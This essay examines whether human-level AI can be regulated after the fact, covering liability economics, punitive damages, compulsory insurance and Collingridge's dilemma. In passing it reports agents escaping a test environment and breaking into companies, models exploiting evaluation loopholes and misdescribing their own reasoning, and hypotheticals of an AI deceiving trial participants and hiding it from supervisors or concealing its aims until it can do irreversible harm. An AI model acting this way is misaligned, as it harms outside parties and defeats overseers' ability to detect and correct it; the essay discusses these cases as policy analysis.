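# Can Human-Level AI Be Regulated After It Is Built?

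## What it means to regulate AI after the fact

After-the-fact (ex post) regulation consists of rules and remedies that apply once a technology exists or has done harm, such as lawsuits, fines, recalls and incident investigations. Before-the-fact (ex ante) regulation requires a company to meet certain conditions before it trains, uses or releases a system, such as obtaining licences, passing tests and putting safeguards in place. Most technologies were regulated only after they were in use and had done harm. People disagree about whether that order can work for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person.

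As of December 2026, the strongest systems do much of that work, though unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, found that leading systems match or exceed experts on standardised tests in many professional and scientific subjects but still fail at some basic tasks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now write most of the code at major AI companies.

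Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed in the meantime. Legal scholars divide over the same problem. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that remedies after harm deserve more attention because prior checks cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when a system is used in the real world. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, examined four British and European regulatory regimes and concluded that retrospective supervision stops working as a way to manage risk once AI acts autonomously. Both sides accept that nobody can fully foresee what such systems will do, but they disagree about whether this weakens prior checks or retrospective supervision more.

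### Three meanings of "after the fact"

Regulating AI "after the fact" can mean after a developer finishes building a system, after the developer releases it, or after the system does harm. The lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, uses "ex post" for legal mechanisms that intervene only after harm has occurred. A commentary on his article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) draws the line earlier, when developers release a system. A rule that applies after release but before any harm is therefore after the fact by the commentary's definition but not by Scherer's.

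Under Scherer's own proposal, a government agency would test finished AI systems and certify the safe ones before companies sell them. Although the systems would already be built, this counts as before-the-fact regulation because companies would seek approval before release.

In March 2023, months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned its use. According to Reed and colleagues, it did so because ChatGPT included personal data in its output without a legitimate ground. The order rested on a breach of data protection law, so the authority could issue it before any user had proved a loss in court.

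Harm can also come before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI models that use tools such as code, files and networks to carry out multi-step tasks) had left a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An investigation after such an event comes too late to prevent the harm, which in this case came from a developer's own test and did not depend on a product launch. A rule that takes effect only at release does not cover internal use, which is a developer's use of a model in its own work and tests.

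There is no exact date on which an AI model is "built". Bengio and colleagues list the stages of development as data collection, two rounds of training, integration into a product, deployment and later updates. These stages overlap, and developers keep modifying a model long after the public starts using it.

### The 2023 open letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) did much to spread the claim that nobody understands or controls these systems. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, wrote that AI laboratories were racing to build ever more powerful "digital minds" that "no one – not even their creators – can understand ...". The letter has footnotes for its statements about the risks of AI but none for this claim, which is an accusation in a campaign document and needs evidence from elsewhere.

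In its open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing compliance. The request was narrower than many readers thought. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute did not want to stop AI research in general or have existing products withdrawn from the market. The letter also called for regulation both before and after the fact, including audits, certification, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

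By early May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures, which are better evidence of wide concern than of expert agreement on the famous phrase. Institute staff wrote the text in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. The other signatories did not help draft it, and the institute acknowledged that some of them disagreed with parts of it.

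No pause came. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work was still advancing rapidly and the public had grown more uneasy. Elon Musk, a prominent signatory, had already said he never expected anyone to agree (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). After a year, Anthony Aguirre wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that companies had if anything sped up. He credited governments with some action: a US executive order directing developers to share safety test results, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the European Union's AI Act.

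In 2026 the idea returned, this time from inside the industry. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to slow or pause the development of the most capable models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, should one become necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further, saying in a statement that coordinated pacing was likely the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

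The Internet Governance Project's sceptical *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) observes that three years after the letter, AI is far more capable and far more widely used, and "humans are still around". That is evidence against predictions of a quick disaster, but it has little bearing on whether developers understand their models, which depends on how those models are made.

### How training leaves a model opaque

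A programmer who writes ordinary software decides what it does line by line, and when it misbehaves someone can usually find the line responsible. Developers of AI models instead gather data and choose an architecture and a training algorithm. The architecture determines how layers of small calculating units, called neurons, connect to one another. Each connection has a strength, or weight, which is a number that the algorithm adjusts. For a language model, the algorithm typically compares the model's guess at the next piece of a text with the real one, then changes the weights to reduce the error slightly. According to Bengio and colleagues, this first round of training covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. In a second round, the algorithm reinforces outputs that people prefer, or that an automatic check confirms as correct, and discourages others.

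This kind of training measures outputs, so any internal arrangement that lowers the error will do, and there is no record of why a changed set of weights works better. A developer can therefore know every detail of the training procedure and read all of the billions of weights it produces without knowing what they do together. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei borrows his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the conditions of training but do not design the internal structure that results.

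Looking inside a model is of limited help because single neurons rarely stand for single ideas. An information sheet from Anthropic compares them to letters, most of which mean nothing until they combine into words, in a language whose spelling nobody knows yet. Interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, has begun to identify some of these combinations. In April 2025, Amodei reported that researchers had found more than 30 million recognisable concepts in one mid-sized commercial model, and he guessed that even a small model may contain a billion or more. Researchers had also traced a few chains of steps. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an internal pattern for Texas becomes active, and then one for Austin. So in 2025 "no one can understand" was too strong if it meant that nobody understood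 anything, but fair if it meant that nobody could fully explain why a large model did a particular thing.

Investigators also cannot rely on the model's own explanation. Fortune (2025) reported a case in which a model described a calculation in its answer, but Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internals and found no evidence that it had done the calculation.

### Understanding, predicting and controlling

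Some experts reply that people depend on one another even though human minds are opaque too. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, warns against a "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system whose internals they do not fully understand. He judges a system by whether it performs reliably under real conditions. He has a point, because the letter did not distinguish between three abilities that can fail separately.

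A model that sorts invoices correctly a million times in a row is predictable enough for an office to use, even if nobody can explain any of its decisions. Programmers know exactly how their chess programs search for moves but cannot predict the moves, some of which, as Scherer notes, violate human chess principles. These surprises are harmless, and the owners keep control, because the programs can only play chess. A bank may understand the rules of its trading software and know what it will do in a given market, yet lack control because the software can complete trades within nanoseconds, too fast for anyone to step in.

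Kapoor's argument works best where tests resemble real use, which is less certain for the newest models than it was for earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real-world deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use. The comparison with people also has limits. Employers are responsible for staff even though they cannot read their thoughts, but Reed and colleagues consider AI agents less predictable than employees, because an agent's decisions do not come from human mental processes and its tolerance for risk may differ from its user's in ways that are hard to detect.

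### Scherer's map of the obstacles

Scherer sorted the difficulties of regulating AI by the phase in which they arise, and found four during development. The work can be discreet, needing little visible infrastructure. It can be diffuse, with contributors scattered across countries. It can be discrete, with people making separate components at different times without coordinating. It can also be opaque, because companies keep their code secret and outsiders may not be able to tell how a product works.

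A decade later the list needs correcting. A leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, and Bengio and colleagues put the number of specialised chips for the main training stage in the tens or hundreds of thousands. Work on that scale is hard to hide. Scherer expected that large, visible corporations would probably make the most important advances, which was partly why he thought regulation feasible. Responsibility is still scattered, though in a different form. One company trains a model, others adapt it, and a bank or hospital uses it, so no single party has a complete picture of the system, as Reed and colleagues observe. AI systems have also become more opaque. Scherer suggested that legislators could require companies to publish their code, which would reduce secrecy but do much less to explain a model that its own makers cannot interpret.

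Scherer saw a different set of problems after an AI system is developed, the first of which is foreseeability. C-Path, a program for analysing cancer tissue, found that the tissue around a breast tumour predicted a patient's outcome better than the cancer cells did, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. Designers want systems that can produce unexpected results like this, but they do not choose which ones. If an unexpected result injures someone, a court may decide that no designer could have foreseen it. The court may even treat what the system learned after its release as a new cause that relieves the designer of responsibility. The victim would then have nobody to sue, a gap in liability that Scherer feared. The problem grows with the number of firms behind a product, because each can blame the others.

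The other problem that arises after a system is built is control. Scherer distinguished a local loss of control, in which the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a general loss, in which no human can. Later writers often use "loss of control" for an intermediate case, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot promptly notice, stop or correct it. Scherer thought the control problem might make after-the-fact regulation ineffective, especially where the risk is catastrophic, but that it did not make development harder to regulate beforehand. He wrote that action in advance would be necessary if systems able to resist human control proved more than a theoretical possibility.

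The IEET commentary accepts the worry about control but plays down the one about foreseeability. Courts already apply strict liability, under which a defendant pays for harm even if it was not careless, and vicarious liability, under which one party answers for the acts of another. Legislators could extend both to AI. Scherer's certification scheme has similar rules. Makers of certified systems would pay only if the victim proved negligence, or too little care, while everyone in the supply chain of an uncertified system would be strictly liable for the whole loss. Such rules can settle who pays and may make companies more careful, but they do not give anyone the means to stop a system that is already causing damage.

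### Five conditions for acting afterwards

Lawsuits, recalls and investigations work differently, but they rely on much the same assumptions about the harm they respond to. The five conditions below informally summarize those assumptions. No court applies them as a test.

1. Someone notices the harm. This is less automatic than it sounds, since regulation can reward ignorance: Reed and colleagues point out that a firm with minimal monitoring can plausibly plead that it did not know, while a firm with thorough monitoring collects evidence against itself.
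2. Someone can trace the harm to a person or company that must answer for it. The Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring had wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected frauds, argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The data protection regulator rejected the defence. Tracing worked there, although many families had by then suffered serious long-term damage.
3. Investigators can understand what went wrong well enough to prevent a repetition. Reed and colleagues doubt this for agents, whose exact behaviour is hard to reproduce, so that one incident offers little insight into whether the same system will fail that way again.
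4. Someone can stop the system. A developer can cut off access to a hosted model, which runs only on computers that the developer or its partners control. It cannot do so with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and keep.
5. The harm is small enough for society to survive and for someone to compensate. Scherer foresaw insolvent defendants and proposed a public fund for their victims, which would help with a large bill but not with an irreversible catastrophe.

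The list does not include foresight. The main attraction of acting afterwards is that a regulator need not guess every failure in advance. This advantage is only partial, because negligence law still requires foresight: a company is judged by what a careful company should have expected. And if nobody can predict what a system will do, nobody can promise that its first serious failure will meet the fifth condition.

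All five conditions must also be met in time. A lawsuit goes through pleadings, the exchange of evidence and pretrial motions before it reaches trial, and Scherer warned that courts in a single jurisdiction may take years to settle their rules for a new technology. A slow ruling can still improve the next product when the harm is limited and the product changes little. But the fourth condition can fail much sooner. A developer may be able to withdraw a dangerous model one day and lose that ability the next because someone has copied the weights, which no later judgment can recover.

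## Economic models of liability and prior regulation

Courts act after the harm, but a developer that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, so even slow lawsuits may make AI safer. Economists have worked out how strong that incentive is and when a government does better by setting safety rules in advance.

Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School wrote the standard treatment, which he circulated in working papers in 1983 and published in 1984. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is preferable. The mathematics and examples below come from a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983).

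The choice between liability and prior regulation depends partly on who knows more about the risk. Someone who fells a tree in a back garden can judge the danger to the neighbour's garage far better than an agency could, and liability leaves the decision to that person. For a pollutant whose effects only specialists understand, a regulator may know more. It also matters whether the injurer can pay, since a dam collapse can cost more than its owner has. Another factor is whether the injurer would be sued. A patient with lung cancer may never learn whether the cause was a workplace, medical X-rays or nature. Administrative costs also differ, because courts cost money only when someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to check everybody, including those who would never have caused an accident.

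These factors cover most of the five conditions for acting afterwards, but not the ability to stop a system. Shavell treats an accident as a single loss of a given size. With AI, the size of the loss may depend on how quickly the developer can stop the system.

For frontier AI, some of these factors favour liability and others favour prior regulation. Developers know their models better than officials do, which favours liability. But as Bengio and colleagues note, victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk. When several firms share responsibility, each also has a fair chance of escaping liability. Administrative cost probably matters least, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

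### How a firm decides on a precaution

In Shavell's model a firm chooses how much to spend on care, written x. Spending more lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that does harm h. Society does best when x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. The firm instead minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the probability that it has to answer for the harm in court, y is its assets, and min(h, y) is whichever of the harm and the assets is smaller. For a single precaution this gives a simple rule: the firm takes it when it costs less than the resulting fall in the damages the firm expects to pay.

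Suppose a $40 million precaution would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%. It would reduce expected harm by $100 million, so it is well worth taking. But a firm that can pay only $2 billion in damages would reduce its own expected loss by only 1% of that, or $20 million, so it would decline. The firm would break even on the precaution only if it could pay $4 billion.

A firm that can pay in full but expects courts to hold it liable only 30% of the time saves $30 million and also declines. Extra wealth would not change its decision. In principle, courts could make up for the low odds by raising the award to about $33 billion, but that works only if the firm can pay that much.

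Because the two weaknesses multiply, a firm may decline a precaution that it would take if only one were present. A firm with $6 billion would take the precaution if victims always won, and a firm able to pay in full would take it if they won half the time. But a firm that has $6 billion and loses only half its cases would decline, because the precaution would cut its expected liability by only $30 million, which is less than the precaution costs.

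A regulator can require precautions even from firms that have few assets or are unlikely to be sued. But in Shavell's model, the regulator knows only how potential harm varies across firms, not how much harm any particular firm could cause. It therefore sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. In his numerical example, firms could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best single standard required each to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone did better than this standard when firms had $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, but worse when they had $60,000 and a 50% chance. In the first case, combining liability with a lower standard of $70 did better still, and the threat of damages led most firms to spend more than the standard required. In the second case, liability was too weak to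 improve on regulation alone.

### Developers that cannot pay

Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it could not pay the damages a court might award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The company may build the plant even if it is not worth the risk, and may then spend too little on safety.

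Shavell found that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, the precaution only halves the $2 billion firm's chance of having to pay. Under negligence, if the court counts the precaution as part of proper care, taking it removes the liability altogether. The firm then avoids a 2% chance of losing $2 billion, an expected loss of $40 million, which equals the cost of the precaution. The wealth a firm needs for the precaution to break even therefore falls from $4 billion to $2 billion. But the court has to know which precautions were due, and that is hard to establish for a technology that its makers do not fully understand.

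How many AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) considers whether they could pay $20 billion, most or all of which insurers could feasibly cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with net assets in the hundreds of billions, almost certainly could, while many start-ups plausibly could not. OpenAI was a doubtful case because, although investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, by one estimate it had lost $5 billion the year before. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

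Those figures are out of date. A $20 billion judgment is 2% of the value of a developer valued near $1 trillion, but the developer might still struggle to pay it. Its valuation is its share price multiplied by the number of shares, and it rests largely on the profits investors expect. The accident that leads to the judgment may also destroy that expectation, and the company could sell new shares to pay its victims only if investors still wanted them. Trout adds that AI start-ups own mostly intangible assets, such as algorithms and know-how, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and that their staff can leave for rivals because California does not enforce non-compete clauses.

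A developer's high valuation does more to deter accidents than to help compensate victims. Owners with $1 trillion at stake have a strong reason to avoid ruin, even if victims could collect only a fraction of that sum. Trout criticises the judgment-proof model for omitting this incentive, since it counts only a firm's present assets and not its future profits. Inability to pay is therefore probably not the main weakness of liability when the richest developers cause harms in the tens of billions of dollars.

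Even wealthy owners may have too little incentive to prevent the largest harms, because they can't lose more than they own. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A precaution that lowered the chance of such a loss by one in ten thousand would be worth $1.6 billion to society, but at most $100 million to owners with $1 trillion to lose.

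Trout had earlier treated inability to pay as the industry's main distortion, and was surprised to end up thinking that competition may matter as much or more. Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash, because they believe that whoever wins the race to advanced AI will shape the future of humanity. If that guess is right, the model overestimates how much financial incentives influence them.

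### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), makes the most ambitious case for acting after the fact. It starts from the fact that developers gain from powerful systems while outsiders bear much of the risk. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, can make developers pay for the harm they cause.

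In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) prefers strict liability because courts examine too few of a defendant's choices under negligence. When a driver runs over a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have been enough. In AI cases, Weil expects courts to ask whether a company followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built the system at all, given how little anyone knew about making it safe. Under strict liability, the company has to consider that question itself, because it pays for the harm even if it was not negligent.

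Strict liability still cannot charge for harms too large for anyone to pay for. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI is of this kind. He proposes charging for it indirectly, through punitive damages (money awarded on top of compensation) in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, which the court divides among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20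 million on top of compensation. A developer that foresees such awards has a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe, even though nobody could collect damages after the catastrophe itself.

In practice a harmful system may injure many people in different ways. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, therefore gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

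S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm too large to compensate, $2 billion in the example. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the injury is related to the catastrophe. If measures that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If the same measures reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this value over all the compensable injuries. Without this adjustment, a company could reduce the damages it pays by preventing embarrassing small accidents while leaving the risk of catastrophe unchanged.

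American courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the compensation. In the clinical trial, the punitive award is 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts have the power to relax these limits, but he would prefer that legislatures do so in advance.

Estimating N is a harder obstacle. Weil suggests testing whether a system could cause a catastrophe by each route and how likely it would be to do so. A jury would then judge the risk by what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or deployed the system. He points out that regulators also need some estimate of the danger, and need it before any system has failed. That is a fair reply, but an error matters more under his scheme. A regulator can justify a cheap precaution without knowing whether the chance of catastrophe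 is 0.2% or 0.02%, but the punitive award would be $2 billion at the higher figure and $200 million at the lower.

### A catastrophe with no smaller warning

The scheme works only if a smaller accident comes first. Suppose the deception in the clinical trial had only a one-in-ten chance of ending in a successful lawsuit. The developer would then expect to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. To restore the full incentive, the court would have to award $20 billion. If the chance were one in a thousand, the award would have to be $2 trillion, which no developer could pay. Weil's formula includes this correction if CT means the harm expected in advance, as he defines it. But he also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has done, which would omit the correction.

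An AI system might behave well in every small matter and reveal its real aims only once it can do irreparable damage. Because it injures nobody beforehand, nobody sues, and the developer's expected punitive damages are zero. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that liability gives developers too little reason to reduce an uninsurable risk that is unlikely to produce warnings. Elsewhere he writes that he sees no strong reason to think such cases likely, but he offers no strong evidence that they are unlikely either. The same gap can exist without deliberate concealment. If engineers discover a dangerous flaw before it hurts anyone, they have had a warning, but there is no injured plaintiff to bring a case.

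### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would make developers pay for risk before any accident. If the $2 billion firm had to insure itself for the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it. The $100 million saving would lead the firm to take the precaution. This works only if the insurer can observe what the firm does. Otherwise the insurer has to charge the same premium either way, and the firm saves nothing by taking the precaution, compared with $20 million if it were uninsured. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) draws the same distinction and adds that such rules may keep poorer firms out of worthwhile activities.

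Insurance does not replace liability, because a company that owes nothing for an accident has little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025) commented on plans for AI regulation in California in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, and objected to the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose.

Nuclear power is the usual precedent. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for a reactor accident at the maximum insurance available, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a similar arrangement for AI developers. They would be strictly liable for catastrophic events and near misses, nobody else would be liable, and they would have to carry insurance up to a cap. Because the sums are so large, insurers would have to pool their funds, as nuclear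 insurers did, and they would then have good reason to inspect the developers they cover and pay for safety research.

Part of Trout's evidence that such supervision can work is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. A mutual insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to join the institute. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs.

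Weil rejects the nuclear precedent. He argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear all of the extreme risk, which a cap would prevent. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a company pays, so a higher cap backed by insurance is an improvement, and that premiums would be prohibitive without any cap. Trout also guesses that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. Both arguments can be right, since the higher cap improves on bankruptcy but still leaves the largest losses to the public.

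A different objection is that insurers may find catastrophic AI risk too uncertain to price and cover (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). Trout replies that nuclear insurers also lacked accident statistics, and instead modelled how accidents might happen. But engineers cannot follow the workings of a large AI model part by part, as they can with a reactor's design, so an insurer may understand a developer's procedures and still not know how much they reduce the danger.

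*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government insurance scheme for risks that no private insurer would take. Developers would pay fees based on how dangerous experts judged their systems to be, and the experts would be surveyed using a method designed to reward honest answers. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, these fees don't require an earlier accident. The scheme is therefore not regulation after the fact, since developers pay based on a forecast.

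### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that when a frontier developer goes bankrupt, the others cover what it cannot pay. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, estimated from figures such as computing power and AI revenue. The proposal follows the American system in which surviving insurers cover the obligations of failed ones. Friedman expects rivals to watch one another, share safety techniques and perhaps form their own mutual insurer.

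The worked example shows that this mechanism works indirectly. If a firm with $2 billion causes a $10 billion harm, its rivals owe the other $8 billion. The firm still has only $2 billion to lose, so the precaution would save it only $20 million, and it declines. The precaution would save the rivals together 1% of $8 billion, or $80 million, so it would be worth their while to fund it or insist on it. They can do so only if they know about the danger and can influence a competitor that guards its secrets. Basing each company's share on revenue and computing power also rewards it for being small rather than for being careful. Friedman does not present the scheme as a complete solution, and a loss of $16 trillion could bankrupt the whole group.

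### Should tort law come second?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should support prior regulation and fill the gap until it arrives, but should not replace it. Besides the limit on what a company can pay, they note that causation is hard to prove. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Weil answers that AI harms should at least be easier to trace than the harms of greenhouse gases, where nobody can connect one company's emissions to one flood. But AI harms could be easier to trace than that and still be hard to trace. In the worked example, a developer that expects to escape liability 70% of the time skips the precaution, however rich it is.

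Another objection is that courts are slow, and most cases settle before they produce a ruling that could guide anyone else. Weil replies that decisions depend on the expectation of paying damages, so a legislature could state the rules now and leave the courts to apply them later. This addresses the worry about unclear law, but it does not help if the harm spreads faster than anyone can stop it.

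Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that strict liability would discourage innovation that does more good than harm, because a developer would pay for all the damage but receive only part of the benefit. Weil would reward the benefits separately, through grants, prizes and tax credits, and use liability to address the damage. Schwartzstein and Shleifer partly support the concern about innovation. In their model, both courts and regulators make mistakes about which firms need precautions, and replacing lawsuits with regulation can be efficient when an activity's benefits to society exceed the harm expected from too little care. The result depends on how competent courts and regulators are, and on whether the benefits of AI are that large.

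Strict liability may also be bad for potential victims. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that it could sharply raise what people pay to insure themselves against injury. If the extra safety is worth less than the extra cost, the rule harms the people it was meant to protect. Weil's argument about narrow questions in court does not answer this objection, because it concerns the developer's incentives, not the price of insurance. A compromise would be to keep the negligence standard but make the developer prove that it took reasonable care. This would ease the victim's burden of proof, though a court would still have to decide what counts as reasonable care.

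Shavell observed in 1986 that, under regulation alone, a company that follows every rule pays nothing for the danger that remains, so it may still do too much of a risky activity. Liability can charge for that danger, which favours Weil's position. The two sides are closer than their articles' titles suggest. Weil wants compulsory insurance that rises with a system's dangerous capabilities, which he calls a hybrid, and allows that some direct regulation of open-weight models may be necessary. His critics want tort law to stay in force once regulation is in place. Both positions fit Shavell's finding that a minimum standard combined with liability often does better than either alone.

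### When the developer does not know the risk either

Shavell's basic model assumes that the firm knows exactly how much danger it creates, and this knowledge gives liability its great advantage over regulation. Frontier developers lack it. Suppose a developer would certainly be held liable for a disaster and could pay the damages in full, but believes that the $40 million precaution would lower the chance of disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%, when the true figures are 2% and 1%. It expects the precaution to save only $10 million in damages, so it declines. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a "winner's curse", in which the companies that press ahead hardest are those that think their models safest, whether or not they are right. Weil again proposes compulsory insurance, because an insurer would judge the risk more cautiously.

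In an extension of the model, Shavell split the harm into one part that only the firm knows and another that only the regulator knows. In his example, the regulator's part was $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and firms assumed it was $10,000. When it was $20,000, the best standard to combine with liability rose from $70 to $81. When it was zero, no standard was necessary, because firms overestimated the harm and were already taking enough care. The firm and the regulator together knew the full harm in this example, but part of the harm from an opaque AI model may be unknown to both. The firm's own calculation and the official standard would then both be based on the wrong figure.

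The choice then depends more on who will discover the danger. Strict liability helps because ignorance is no defence, whereas a negligence rule can reward a company for not looking. A regulator could order every developer to run the same tests and compare the results, but it would still need tests that reveal the danger. If nobody knows which precaution would work, the threat of damages can only encourage a company to do more research or to wait. A company that thinks its system is safe has little reason to wait.

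*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes the problem as one of Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody can assign reliable probabilities. Its case for better remedies is sensible for harms that leave victims to compensate and someone to pay them, but it helps less with the decision Shavell modelled, which the developer has to make before the accident.

A model of this kind can show what follows from its assumptions and how much they would have to change to reverse the result. It shows, for instance, that making developers richer does not help victims who cannot prove their case. It cannot be used to estimate how much a precaution reduces the chance of harm, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate this. If the $40 million precaution cut that chance only from 2% to 1.9%, it would save $10 million in expected harm and would not be worth taking. Shavell thought his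 theory broadly matched practice, in which courts mainly deal with ordinary accidents and regulators with environmental hazards, but he warned that the match was very approximate, partly because interest groups influence the rules.

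## Arguments about irreversible mistakes and unpredictable machines

In Shavell's model, a court can set damages for an accident and the next firm can learn from it. Neither may be possible if people recognise a mistake too late to undo it. Philosophers and scholars of technology studied this problem long before human-level AI was in prospect. Computer scientists have since added the worry that nobody can reliably predict what a sufficiently capable machine will do, or stop it.

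### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the best-known version of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling discuss this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

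Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers could have changed its design easily, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see these effects, but by then so much else depended on the car that changing it was slow and expensive.

Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless, so he looked for technologies that people could still change at a late stage. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and the damage is small and easy to put right. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and avoiding large, unrecoverable investments. He distrusted projects with long lead times, heavy capital costs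 and specialised infrastructure. He also warned that competition can narrow the choice, because rivals race to improve the same design and stop exploring others.

By these standards, frontier AI is a mixed case. A developer can replace or withdraw a hosted model far more easily than a city can replace its roads, but nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded. Frontier AI also depends on huge data centres and specialised chips, and companies reorganise their work around the models they use. Withdrawing one faulty model may therefore be easy even when giving up the technology is hard.

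Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew that cars would cause it. Collingridge's own advice is therefore hard to follow if forecasting is as hopeless as he believed. Croy suggests a weaker rule, that some of the options under development should always be correctable. Croy's objection has less force for AI today than for the car in 1908, since developers already know about several kinds of harm and can at least estimate what it costs to monitor for them.

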